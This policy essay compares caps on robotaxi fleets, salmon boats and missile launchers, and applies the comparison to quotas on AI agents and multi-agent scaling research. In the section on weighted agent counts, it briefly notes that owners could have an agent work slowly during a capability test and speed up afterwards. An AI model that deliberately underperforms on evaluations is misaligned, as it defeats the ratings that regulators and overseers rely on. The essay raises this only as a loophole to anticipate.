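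Many of the people affected drive part-time. One witness at the hearing was a security officer who drives for Uber and Lyft for five or six hours after a nine-hour shift. Mondaq puts the number of gig workers in Washington at about 35,000, which may include people who deliver food and parcels. If they averaged 20 hours a week, 4,480 of them, or about 13 per cent, would do the same work as 2,240 full-time drivers, and councillors could decide whether that was too many.

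### Waymo's rides per car

A cap of this kind works only if each car's output stays roughly constant. Waymo has grown quickly enough to test this. It reported about 150,000 paid rides a week in late October 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. At a Minneapolis hearing in September 2026, a speaker said the figure was more than 500,000, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*.

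Fleet counts are harder to find. Waymo's recall filings with the federal road safety regulator reportedly covered 1,212 cars in May 2025 and 3,791 in May 2026. The 2025 filing concerned cars running software from before November 2024, so its count is best paired with the ride figure for that autumn. Waymo gave a figure of roughly 1,500 cars in spring 2025, which is a better number for that period.

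| | Paid rides per week | Cars | Rides per car per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 150,000 | 1,212 | 124 |
| Spring 2025 | 250,000 | 1,500 | 167 |
| Mid-2026 | 500,000 | 3,791 | 132 |

The counts in the table show that Waymo's rides doubled between spring 2025 and mid-2026, while its fleet grew about two and a half times. They do not support the claim in some accounts that Waymo doubled its rides with the same 3,000 or so cars, which would mean that each car's output had doubled. The figures are rough because the ride numbers are round, the dates do not match exactly, and a recall can include cars that are not yet carrying passengers. Still, the size of the fleet has been a fair guide to the number of rides.

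If a full-time human driver completes two rides an hour, or 80 a week, then 132 rides are the work of 1.65 drivers. This is well below the worst case of 2.8, so a capped company could get more out of each car in several ways:

- Faster charging and cleaning could cut the share of cars off the road from a third to a sixth. Each car would then work 140 hours a week instead of 112, a gain of a quarter.
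- Better dispatch could reduce empty driving. About 40 per cent of the miles that self-driving cars cover in California are without a passenger, according to the figure that Portland's officials used. Halving this would raise the share of miles with a passenger from 60 to 80 per cent, a gain of a third.
- A car could carry two parties going the same way, which would double the number of passengers it serves per mile.

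Together these changes would multiply a car's output by about 3.3, and the ten-seat vehicles that worried Parker could increase it further. A cap of 800 cars could therefore allow more than three times the displacement it did at first. But each of these gains has a limit, because empty miles cannot fall below zero and a car cannot run more than 168 hours a week. The fishing boats and missile launchers under older caps had much more room to grow in power.

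Washington could have avoided the problem by limiting rides instead of cars. Allen's original bill would have required every company to report its trips and miles each quarter, separating miles driven with a passenger, on the way to one, and for any other purpose. With this data the city could have capped the number of robotaxi trips, or their share of all taxi and rideshare trips. Neither limit would loosen when a company improved its dispatch or charged its cars faster.

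The tax per mile also grows with use, so it tracks displacement better than a fleet cap does, but the amounts were small. If 800 cars from four companies each drove 150 miles a day, the tax and fees in the original bill would have raised about 7.3 million dollars a year for drivers' training, or roughly 3,250 dollars for each of the 2,240 full-time drivers displaced in the worst case. Under the revised bill, which lowered the charges and reserved only a quarter of the money for retraining, each driver would have got about 400 dollars. Allen's revision made it cheaper for companies to enter the city, and much of that saving would have come out of the money for retraining drivers.

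### Drivers' pay

Counting displaced drivers misses part of the harm. Most rideshare drivers work for themselves, so when robotaxis arrive, they wait longer between rides or accept lower fares rather than being dismissed.

One study reportedly found that taxi drivers' income fell by about 11 per cent after robotaxis came to Wuhan, a Chinese city where the technology company Baidu runs a large service. Ride-hailing apps, which also compete heavily with Chinese taxi drivers, may have caused some or all of that fall. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare Wuhan with similar cities that had the apps but no robotaxis. Even a reliable estimate for one city would not show how much further income falls as the fleet grows, which Portland and Washington would need to know to choose between 225 cars and 800.

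Lyft is more hopeful. Marissa Tuell, who manages its policy on self-driving cars, told the Washington hearing that cash machines had not eliminated bank tellers and that robotaxis and human drivers would coexist, according to Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026). She may be right about jobs, but drivers can keep working and still earn less. Lyft also stands to gain if cities let robotaxis in.

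A fleet cap would probably protect drivers' pay per ride better than their number of rides. If 800 robotaxis are already busy, a company gains nothing by cutting its fares to attract more passengers. It will do better to charge about what human drivers charge and keep the money that would have gone to a driver's wages. Drivers would then face less pressure on fares, but passengers would pay as much as before. A cap can therefore slow the loss of work while doing little about the shift of income from workers to the owners of AI systems.

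### Requiring a paid person in the car

Minneapolis tried to protect drivers without limiting the number of cars. On 1 October 2026, its council voted 7 to 6 to pass an ordinance that would have required a human "safety monitor" in every robotaxi. The monitor would have had to hold a driving licence, earn at least the legal minimum wage and have immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis approves requiring person inside driverless vehicles*. Councilmember Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, said that the livelihoods of nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers were at stake.

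Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the monitor requirement. In FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026), he called it "a backdoor way of banning the technology entirely" and compared the monitors to lift operators. FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported on 15 October that the council had failed to override him. Portland's councillors were considering a similar requirement that month.

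The rule protects the number of jobs much more tightly than a fleet cap does. Each car would need one person for every hour it drove, so 8,000 robotaxis would employ as many people as 8,000 ordinary taxis working the same hours. Better dispatch and software would not remove any of those jobs unless they kept cars fuller and the company therefore needed fewer cars.

But the monitor might earn less than the driver did, since the ordinance guaranteed only the minimum wage. The job would also change, since a person who sits at the wheel while software makes every decision resembles the loan officer who approves whatever the computer recommends. And a company that has to pay for both the self-driving equipment and a person has little reason to operate there. Waymo's Adam Lane called the ordinance "a de-facto ban". Wonsley denied this and said it kept robotaxis and rideshare companies on a level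 playing field. If Lane was right about the costs, the ordinance would have had the same effect as a fleet cap of zero.

Allen's revised bill contained a less drastic version of the same idea. It would have let the city decide how many cars each of a robotaxi company's remote operators could look after. If the city had chosen ten, and a third of the 800 cars were off the road, the other 533 would need about 53 operators at any moment, or 224 full-time jobs to provide cover around the clock. That is a tenth of the 2,240 driving jobs in the worst case. At one car per operator, the companies would have to employ 2,240 people, as they would under the Minneapolis rule. A city could slow the loss of jobs without limiting the number of cars by gradually raising the number of cars per operator.

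### What a cap costs in crashes

Any rule that keeps robotaxis off the road leaves more of the driving to people, and the evidence so far suggests that people crash more. Waymo reported that, over 271 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over comparable distances, and 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An outside check matters because Waymo is reporting on its own product.

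According to Ibrahim, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that car insurers fund, found in July 2026 that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people must report to the police. Insurers pay for crashes, so they have good reason to count them accurately. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the results held "on a limited scale". The results also can't yet show much about deaths, because American drivers kill fewer than two people per 100 million miles and would be expected to kill only three or four over 271 million miles.

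Per-mile comparisons overstate the safety benefit of robotaxis because robotaxis drive some of their miles empty. If a robotaxi drives 100 miles and 40 of them are empty, it replaces only 60 miles in a passenger's own car. With an injury-crash rate 81 per cent lower than a person's, it would cause as many injury crashes in those 100 miles as a person causes in 19, which is still 68 per cent fewer than in the 60 miles it replaced. The gain is smaller if the passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train, though Ibrahim cites research suggesting that public transport keeps most of its riders where the service is good.

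The trade-off can be roughly estimated by guessing that human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles and that each robotaxi drives 150 miles a day, 40 per cent of them without a passenger. On those guesses, adding 800 robotaxis would prevent about 54 injury crashes a year and displace at most 2,240 full-time drivers. A city that refuses those cars protects up to 41 jobs for each injury crash it fails to prevent. Officials who set a cap are making this trade-off even if they don't calculate it.

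Washington also had objections unrelated to jobs. Allen's letter mentions Waymo cars that stopped working after a power cut and others that illegally passed stopped school buses. A small fleet in the first year lets a city discover such faults while they affect few cars. This is a better argument for Portland's cap of 225 than protecting drivers' jobs.

The Chamber of Commerce and the Institute for Progress both wanted Washington to let fleets grow as companies met targets. The Chamber's targets would be for safety. Letting fleets grow this way would reduce the number of crashes resulting from the cap, but the cap would no longer protect drivers as the city had intended, because the better the cars drove, the sooner the city would allow enough of them to replace those drivers.

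## Fishing licences and missile launchers: capping units while each unit grows stronger

A robotaxi company under a fleet cap could perhaps triple what each car does, but traffic and the length of the week prevent larger gains. Fishing boats and missile launchers had much more room to grow in power. Canada began limiting the number of its Pacific salmon boats in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their missile launchers in 1972. Both limits restrained the number of units, but the units' combined power kept growing.

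### British Columbia's salmon boats

Fisheries that are open to everyone tend to attract too many boats. When the price of fish rises, owners buy more and bigger boats, but the total catch doesn't grow, so it costs more to catch the same fish. In 1968 Canada's fisheries minister, Jack Davis, announced a plan to stop this in the salmon fishery off British Columbia. The government would freeze the number of boats, buy out the surplus and then modernise the rest, so that the remaining fishermen could earn more.

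The main licences, 5,870 according to NiCHE's *Troubling the License* (2020), went to boats that had landed at least 10,000 pounds of pink or chum salmon in the 1967 or 1968 season. The owner of such a boat could replace it and keep the licence. Boats with smaller catches got a licence that ended when the boat was retired, so the plan removed the weakest boats first.

The fullest account of the results comes from Pearse (1982), in *Turning the Tide*, the report of a public inquiry into Canada's Pacific fisheries. The number of boats landing salmon fell by 23 per cent between 1969 and 1980, partly because the government bought some of them between 1971 and 1974. Over the same period, Pearse estimated, the fleet's fishing capacity "doubled or perhaps trebled". Dividing one by the other gives the growth in each boat's power:

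| | 1969 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Boats landing salmon | 6,104 | 4,707 |
| Seiners among them | 369 | 532 |
| Fleet capacity (1969 = 1) | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Capacity per boat (1969 = 1) | 1 | 2.6 to 3.9 |

Seiners, which surround a school of fish with a large net, became more common because they catch so much. In 1980, seiners that fished only for salmon landed about $89,000 worth each, nearly seven times as much as the average gillnetter, a smaller boat that hangs a net for fish to swim into. Owners could combine the licensed tonnage of several small boats into one large boat, a practice called pyramiding.

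Owners replaced their boats with larger ones, often several times larger, so the government required each new boat to be no longer and no heavier than the old one. Later it banned pyramiding. Owners then invested in better gear and equipment, which the rules on length and tonnage did not cover. By 1981, Pearse thought, the capital invested in the fleet was probably several times what it had been when the plan began.

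Counting boats also weakened a rule about who could own them. The minister had told the fish-processing companies that they could not own more than 13.2 per cent of the boats, their share in 1969. Their share fell to about 11 per cent by 1981, partly because they had merged small boats into large seiners, which reduced their number of boats without necessarily reducing their share of the catch.

Pearse had no similar salmon fishery without a cap for comparison, so his figures can't show how large the fleet would have become without one. Salmon prices rose a great deal in the 1970s, and without the licences the coast might have had more boats as well as stronger ones. He credited the plan with taking the first steps towards control, but it failed in its main purpose. He estimated that fleets half the size could have caught all the salmon and roe-herring at half the cost, saving 75 to 100 million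 dollars a year.

### From limits on boats to limits on the catch

Fisheries economists call this capital stuffing. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Fishing* uses the term for upgrading a licensed boat, for example by making it larger, and says this can undo a programme that reduces the number of boats. According to Hakai Magazine, a 2019 paper co-written by Jennifer Silver similarly found that the Davis Plan had produced a smaller fleet with more capital.

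Pearse explained that limiting boat size could not solve the problem because a boat's fishing power depends on its length, tonnage, engine, nets, crew, fish-finding equipment and days at sea. If officials limit some of these, owners will spend more on the others. Rules limiting all of them would be almost impossible to enforce and would prevent any improvement in fishing technology.

He recommended that most fisheries instead give each licence holder a fixed quantity of fish. An owner with a quota of 20 tonnes gains nothing from a boat that could catch 60, and will look for the cheapest way to land 20. British Columbia already had such quotas for abalone and was introducing them for halibut, and Canada's Atlantic coast used them more widely.

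Quotas require reliable records of each boat's landings and are hard to set when fish numbers vary widely from year to year. Pearse therefore kept limits on boats for salmon and roe-herring, with tighter rules. The government was still trying to shrink the salmon fleet in 1996, when it bought back more licences, according to the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission. That plan also let owners buy and combine licences.

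### Missile launchers under SALT I

The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 limited launchers, the underground silos and submarine tubes that fire long-range nuclear missiles. In *SALT I* (1972), both governments promise not to start building more fixed land-based launchers. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported that the United States could have 1,054 of these and the Soviet Union 1,618. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile.

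Each country could add submarine launchers only by giving up older launchers. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States could go from 656 to 710 by giving up 54 old land-based launchers, and the Soviet Union could go from 740 to 950 on similar terms.

By then American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. These warheads are called multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. The table shows the sum of land-based and submarine figures at the end of each year. The figures come from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1989*, except the Soviet figures for 1980 and 1987, which come from an earlier edition by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*. The table leaves out bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

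| Year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1971 | 1,710 | 3,108 | 1,918 | 1,873 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1973 | 1,710 | 5,380 | 2,182 | 2,143 |
| 1974 | 1,710 | 5,768 | 2,266 | 2,227 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1976 | 1,710 | 6,832 | 2,388 | 2,909 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
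| 1978 | 1,710 | 7,264 | 2,400 | 4,948 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |
| 1987 | 1,640 | 7,932 | 2,380 | 9,582 |

Between 1972 and 1979 the United States added no launchers but increased its warheads by 80 per cent. The Soviet Union added 17 per cent more launchers, some of them already under construction in 1972, and tripled its warheads. The Soviet figures are estimates based on the assumption that each missile carried as many warheads as it could, or as many as later treaties attributed to it. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, think it unlikely that all of them did. But the Pentagon's totals, which include bomber weapons, show a similar rise, from 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 to 7,000 at the start of 1981.

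The agreement did not cause the Americans to adopt MIRVs. They had stopped adding launchers by 1967 and deployed their first MIRVs in 1970, both before the 1972 agreement. They upgraded their missiles because one missile with several warheads could hit more targets. The Soviet case fits the pattern of the salmon boats better, because the Soviets were adding launchers quickly until the agreement limited them, and they introduced MIRVs only in 1974–75. But they would probably have copied the American technology without a treaty. The two histories clearly show that a cap on units doesn't stop upgrades. They are weaker evidence that it speeds them up, although it does make upgrading one of the few legal ways to expand.

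The CIA's secret report *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976) concluded that nobody could judge the balance by counting missiles and bombers. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), MIRVs made possible the rise in Soviet warheads that alarmed American politicians a few years later.

### Counting warheads by missile type

Later treaties took account of each missile's power. Satellite photos show silos but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so negotiators assigned a warhead count to each type of missile. SALT II, which President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, limited how many launchers could hold multi-warhead missiles and set a maximum number of warheads for each type.

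*Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, calculated how many warheads this allowed. The Soviets could have 820 land-based launchers for multi-warhead missiles. If 308 of them held the SS-18, with ten warheads each, and the other 512 held the SS-19, with six, the total would be 6,152 warheads. Although the column was attacking the treaty, its calculation shows that the treaty, unlike SALT I, set a maximum.

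The US Senate never ratified SALT II, though both governments said they would respect its limits. In June 1985 the White House announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay under the ceiling on multi-warhead missiles, and in September the navy took the USS *Sam Rayburn* out of service. Soviet warheads on land-based missiles rose from 5,002 in 1980 to 6,420 in 1984 and then stayed there for two years. These estimates rely partly on the treaty's numbers, so they show that the Soviets stopped adding multi-warhead launchers but don't measure how many warheads each missile carried.

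START I, signed in 1991, went further and limited each side to a total of 6,000 warheads, counting each missile as the number of warheads assigned to its type. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it carried. Norris and Cochran estimate that the average American bomber on alert in the Cold War carried about 22 nuclear weapons. Negotiators accepted the lower count largely because bombers take hours to arrive and are poor weapons for a surprise attack. The counting rules therefore reflected how dangerous each weapon seemed as well as how much it carried.

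### When a cap on units still held something back

SALT I did limit the number of launchers. Between 1975 and 1978 the Soviets reduced their land-based launchers from 1,587 to 1,398 while their submarine launchers rose from 771 to 1,002, as the replacement rule required. Their launcher total stopped growing after 1977. If they had kept adding more than 100 launchers a year and then fitted each with MIRVs, they would have had many more warheads by 1987.

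The launcher cap had this effect because a missile can lift only so much weight. SALT I reinforced that limit by forbidding either side to convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. Upgrading was also slow, since a new missile took years to design, test and install. In Canada's salmon fishery, the limit came from officials, who already restricted where and when boats could fish. The fleet's extra power therefore wasted money without increasing the catch.

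A cap on AI agents would have little of this help. A firm can replace the model behind its agents in an afternoon, single agents have been improving quickly, and their speed has no known limit comparable to the weight a rocket can lift. No authority limits the total amount of work that agents may take over, so an agent that doubles its speed can take twice as much work from people, whereas a salmon boat that doubled its power took fish mainly from other boats.

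### A weighted count of AI agents

A government could imitate the later treaties and charge stronger agents more of the quota. Suppose a law gives each firm 1,000 points, and a public laboratory rates each type of agent by how many hours of human work it does in an hour. The weight is the highest speed in the agent's class:

| Class | Hours of human work per hour of running | Weight | Agents allowed with 1,000 points |
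|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | Over 1, up to 5 | 5 | 200 |
| 3 | Over 5, up to 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 4 | Over 20, up to 100 | 100 | 10 |

A firm could also mix classes, for example by running 300 agents of class 1, 40 of class 2, 15 of class 3 and 2 of class 4. The law would have to forbid agents faster than class 4 until the laboratory added a class for them.

Unlike a plain cap on numbers, this sets a maximum on displacement. By the displacement formula, an agent displaces at most 4.2 workers for each unit of speed, so a firm with 1,000 points can displace at most 4,200 workers, whichever classes it chooses. The weights also limit what a firm gains by running fewer, faster agents. Suppose the insurer that went from 150 instances to 75 by using chips twice as fast also moved them from class 1 to class 2. The 75 instances would use 375 points, up from 150. The insurer would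 save points only if the faster instances stayed in class 1.

Setting the weights would be harder than it was for missiles. A warhead is a natural unit, but an agent may draft letters at fifty times human speed and negotiate worse than a trainee. The CIA had a similar problem when it weighted each weapon by its ability to destroy a particular kind of target and added up the results. The Soviets led in explosive power and the weight their missiles could carry, while the Americans led in number of missile warheads and ability to destroy hardened targets. AI developers would argue for whichever test put their own agents in a low class, and officials would face pressure to give way. Under such pressure, the Canadian government licensed about 160 extra boats for salmon because they had caught enough fish of other kinds.

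The weights would also go out of date quickly. The CIA noted that the measures its analysts used in 1976 did not always suit the forces of earlier years, because the weapons had changed. If agents doubled in speed every six months and the laboratory rated them once a year, an agent that started at the top of class 2 would be four times as fast by the next test. A firm with 200 such agents could then displace 16,800 workers instead of 4,200. Raising every weight automatically each year would help, but it would penalise firms whose agents had not improved.

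Owners would also try to get lower ratings. The simplest way would be to have an agent work slowly during the test and speed up afterwards. SALT II limited each existing type of missile to the highest number of warheads anyone had tested on it, and a laboratory could rate an agent by the best result anyone had obtained from it. But a developer can test an agent in private, whereas each superpower could watch the other's missile tests from a distance. A firm could also add faster chips or better software tools after the rating, just as salmon boat owners bought new gear. If the law gave a discount to agents that only advise people, as START I did for bombers, firms would claim that as many of their agents as possible were advisers.

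How the government distributed the points would matter too. In 1889 the Canadian government limited the Fraser River in British Columbia to 500 fishing boats and gave 350 of the licences to canneries in proportion to the amount of fish they could can. Canneries expanded to get more licences, and within three years the number of canneries grew from 12 to 18. The government abandoned the limit in 1892, and a year later there were more than a thousand licences. If firms received points in proportion to the agents they already ran, they would start as many as possible before the law took effect.

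Even with accurate ratings, the points would measure how many workers a firm's agents could displace, not how many they do. In the first section's invented example, a thousand weak agents displaced 100 workers and ten strong ones displaced 420. The weak agents would use all 1,000 points and the strong ones only 200, so the weighted count would still rank the weak fleet higher. The weak agents displaced fewer workers because they ran for only 20 hours a week and most of their output replaced nobody.

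Counting each hour an agent runs against the cap would correct the order. The weak fleet would then use 20,000 weighted hours a week and the strong one 33,600. The law would in effect limit the amount of work agents do rather than their number, much as a halibut quota limits the fish a boat lands. Inspectors would need reliable records of every agent's running time, as fisheries officers need records of landings. They would still not know how much of the work people would otherwise have done.

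## Ten thousand agents on one problem: many weak agents against one strong one

Ten agents working on the same hard problem may get little further than one would alone, or may do worse, but even a weighted count treats them as doing ten times the work of one.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its AI agents had proved this can happen.

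OpenAI had started a week earlier, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the institute's prize problems. It divided its agents into groups and gave them different versions of each problem, asking some to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first settled a related question about fluids without viscosity (internal friction) in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems and showed them that result. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

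The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (word fragments), an average of about 13 million tokens per agent if the winning group produced them all. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Simon Willison, a software developer, calculated on his blog that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost 15 million dollars at the public prices for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI used a stronger internal model, and nobody outside the company knows what it costs to run.

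The proof has passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. OpenAI used Astra to translate the proof into Lean, which took another 17 hours. The check should expose any gap in the logic, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem the institute set. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, which still had to face further scrutiny. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

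By the displacement formula, 10,000 agents running for 88 hours come to 880,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 22,000 full-time employees work in a week. Yet the run displaced almost no paid work, and f was close to zero, because nobody was employing thousands of mathematicians on this problem. A cap of 1,000 agents would have prevented this run but saved hardly any jobs.

The rumours concerned Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, who had solved a different version of the problem, one without viscosity. OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved that version first and denied having seen their work before they released it. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. People who work on unpublished ideas with a company's tools may now worry that the company will overtake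 them, however many agents it runs.

### More agents or more computing power

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, redrew results from OpenAI's announcement in which the share of open mathematics problems that OpenAI's system solved rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power it used. With this relationship, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 1,000 units to 2,000 helps only about as much as going from one unit to two.

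Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI does not say whether the extra computing power went into more agents, more work by each agent, or both. A cap on the number of agents would not limit how much work each one does. If the gains came from more work by each agent, a firm could get them all without adding agents.

The Navier–Stokes run does not settle the question either. It used about 100 times as many agents as the earlier run on fluids without viscosity, but it could also build on the earlier result, and OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. OpenAI's account does not include results for smaller groups working on the same problem with the same help.

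In other OpenAI results, computing power grew more slowly than the number of agents. The company tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with one, four and 16 agents. According to the curves that Crawley and Tanaka fitted, 16 agents wrote about 4.5 times as many tokens as one agent on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and about 7.4 times as many on a test of difficult web searches. Counting agents would therefore have overstated the growth in computing power by a factor of two to four.

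### What a thousand agents add

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, measured the effect of group size more directly. Their agents had six hours to rebuild a program from scratch. They could run the original, but they couldn't read its code or go online. Hidden tests measured how much of the original's behaviour the copy reproduced. The tasks were the five hardest of the 200 in the ProgramBench benchmark, including the video software FFmpeg and the document converter pandoc.

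Every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with the same instructions, and no agent was in charge. Each one chose a part of the program, announced its choice so that others would pick something else, wrote and tested the code, merged it into a shared copy and chose again. The share of tests passed rose with the size of the group:

| Task and change in group size | Tests passed | Points gained per doubling |
|---|---|---|
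| Mean of five tasks, 1 to 8 agents | 19.3% to 20.7% | 0.5 |
| Mean of five tasks, 8 to 32 agents | 20.7% to 26.5% | 2.9 |
| Mean of five tasks, 32 to 128 agents | 26.5% to 28.8% | 1.1 |
| Pandoc, 1 to 128 agents | 33.9% to 50.9% | 2.4 |
| Pandoc, 128 to 1,024 agents | 50.9% to 55.1% | 1.4 |

Crawley and Tanaka describe these gains as logarithmic, which is roughly right, though the gain per doubling varies about sixfold between steps. On pandoc, 1,024 agents passed only 1.6 times as many tests as one agent. The last tests are probably the hardest, so this ratio understates the extra work the group did, but it is far below the thousandfold increase in agents.

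The 1,024 agents also did not all work for six hours. Zhan and colleagues started one every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every three seconds after that, to stop them all claiming the same parts. The last agent started about an hour and three-quarters in, and the score might have been a little higher if every agent had worked the full six hours.

The pandoc figures are discouraging for a regulator, because a law that made the firm cut its agents from 1,024 to 128 would have lowered its score only from 55 to 51 per cent.

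### When extra agents get in the way

Each agent that Zhan and colleagues added brought its own computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, instead gave a whole team roughly the same number of steps as a single agent. They compared one agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and team. In some teams the members worked separately, and in others they talked to one another, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both.

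Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent averaged 34.9 per cent, and a team with a coordinator averaged 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 81 per cent. The work is easy to divide, since one agent can read regulatory filings while another follows the news.

Planning tasks set in the game Minecraft gave the opposite result. A single agent averaged 56.8 per cent, the best kind of team 34.6 per cent, and agents working separately 17 per cent. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one member, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing, and then spent much of its budget on messages.

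On the other four tasks, the best team beat a single agent by at most 9 per cent, and on software repairs every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents start to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordinating them still takes effort. The 45 per cent figure is a rough guide, since their statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in results, two of the six tasks had just 20 test cases, and the AI models they used are now several generations old.

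The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, a single agent passed only 19 per cent of the tests on average, well below the 45 per cent mark. More importantly, their larger groups had more total computing power. A firm under a cap on the number of agents would be in neither study's situation, because it could give its permitted agents as much computing power as it liked. Under a limit on total computing power, it would face the choice that Kim and colleagues studied, and for many tasks it would do best to run a single agent.

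A newer study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), measured coordination overhead in tokens. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's book, which argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. On web development tasks, the tokens used per agent fell as the group grew to about eight agents, then rose. Beyond eight, each added agent used tokens itself and also made the others use more. The finding covers only token use, and a firm in a hurry might still run 50 agents.

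### How many weak agents equal one strong one

Suppose a weak agent passes 20 per cent of some set of tests and each doubling of the group adds g percentage points. A strong agent passes more. If the gap between them is G points, the weak group needs G/g doublings to catch up, so the number of weak agents that match the strong one is

N = 2<sup>G/g</sup>

The number grows very quickly with the gap:

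| Gain per doubling (g) | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 2.5 points | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 1 point | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

Zhan and colleagues found an average gain across five tasks of about 1.35 points per doubling from one agent to 128, which lies between the bottom two rows. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in agents adds about 13.5 points. If a developer releases a model that scores 14 points higher on its own, one copy does slightly better than 1,000 copies of the old model, and a firm capped at 1,000 agents could then switch to 1,000 copies of the new one.

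Whether anyone would use the weak group depends on price. If 256 weak agents match one strong agent, the group is cheaper only if each weak agent costs less than 1/256 as much as the strong one. The group may still finish sooner, even if it costs more.

By this formula some number of weak agents always suffices, which can't be right, since a straight line would eventually pass 100 per cent. Crawley and Tanaka use a curve that levels off instead. If P(1) is one agent's success rate, a group of N succeeds at the rate

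P(N) = 1 − (1 − P(1)) × N<sup>−β</sup>

Here β measures how much the agents gain from working together, and each doubling of the group multiplies the failure rate by 2<sup>−β</sup>. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to the GPT-5.6 Sol results, which OpenAI reported for five levels of reasoning effort per agent. The highest value was 0.328, for web searches at the lowest level, where about eight agents would halve the failure rate. For software flaws, the highest value was 0.069 and the lowest was 0.025, so halving the failure rate would take about 23,000 agents at best and more than a trillion at worst. Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating this far because each curve is fitted to only three group sizes. But the curves show how "a large enough group" can mean eight agents for one task and an impossible number for another.

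On web searches, β was highest when each agent thought least and lowest when each thought most. Extra agents seem to have partly made up for each one thinking less, so a firm that can't add agents could get some of the same benefit by letting each one think longer. The results for software flaws do not show this pattern.

Crawley and Tanaka also consider agents that share a bottleneck, such as one coordinator that has to read every report. The group's useful work then levels off however many agents join. If it levels off at 1,500 times the work of one agent, with β at 0.069 and a weak agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the group succeeds at most about 52 per cent of the time. No number of these agents would match a strong one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The same is true of the Minecraft tasks, for the simpler reason that every team did worse than one agent with the same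 budget.

Mathematics suits large groups of agents unusually well because a computer can check a proof. If each agent had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding one, 69 agents would have about a 50 per cent chance that at least one would succeed, and a proof checker such as Lean would reject the failed attempts. But copies of one model are not independent and often get stuck in the same place. If a proof needs an idea that is beyond the model, each copy's chance is zero, so adding more copies will not help.

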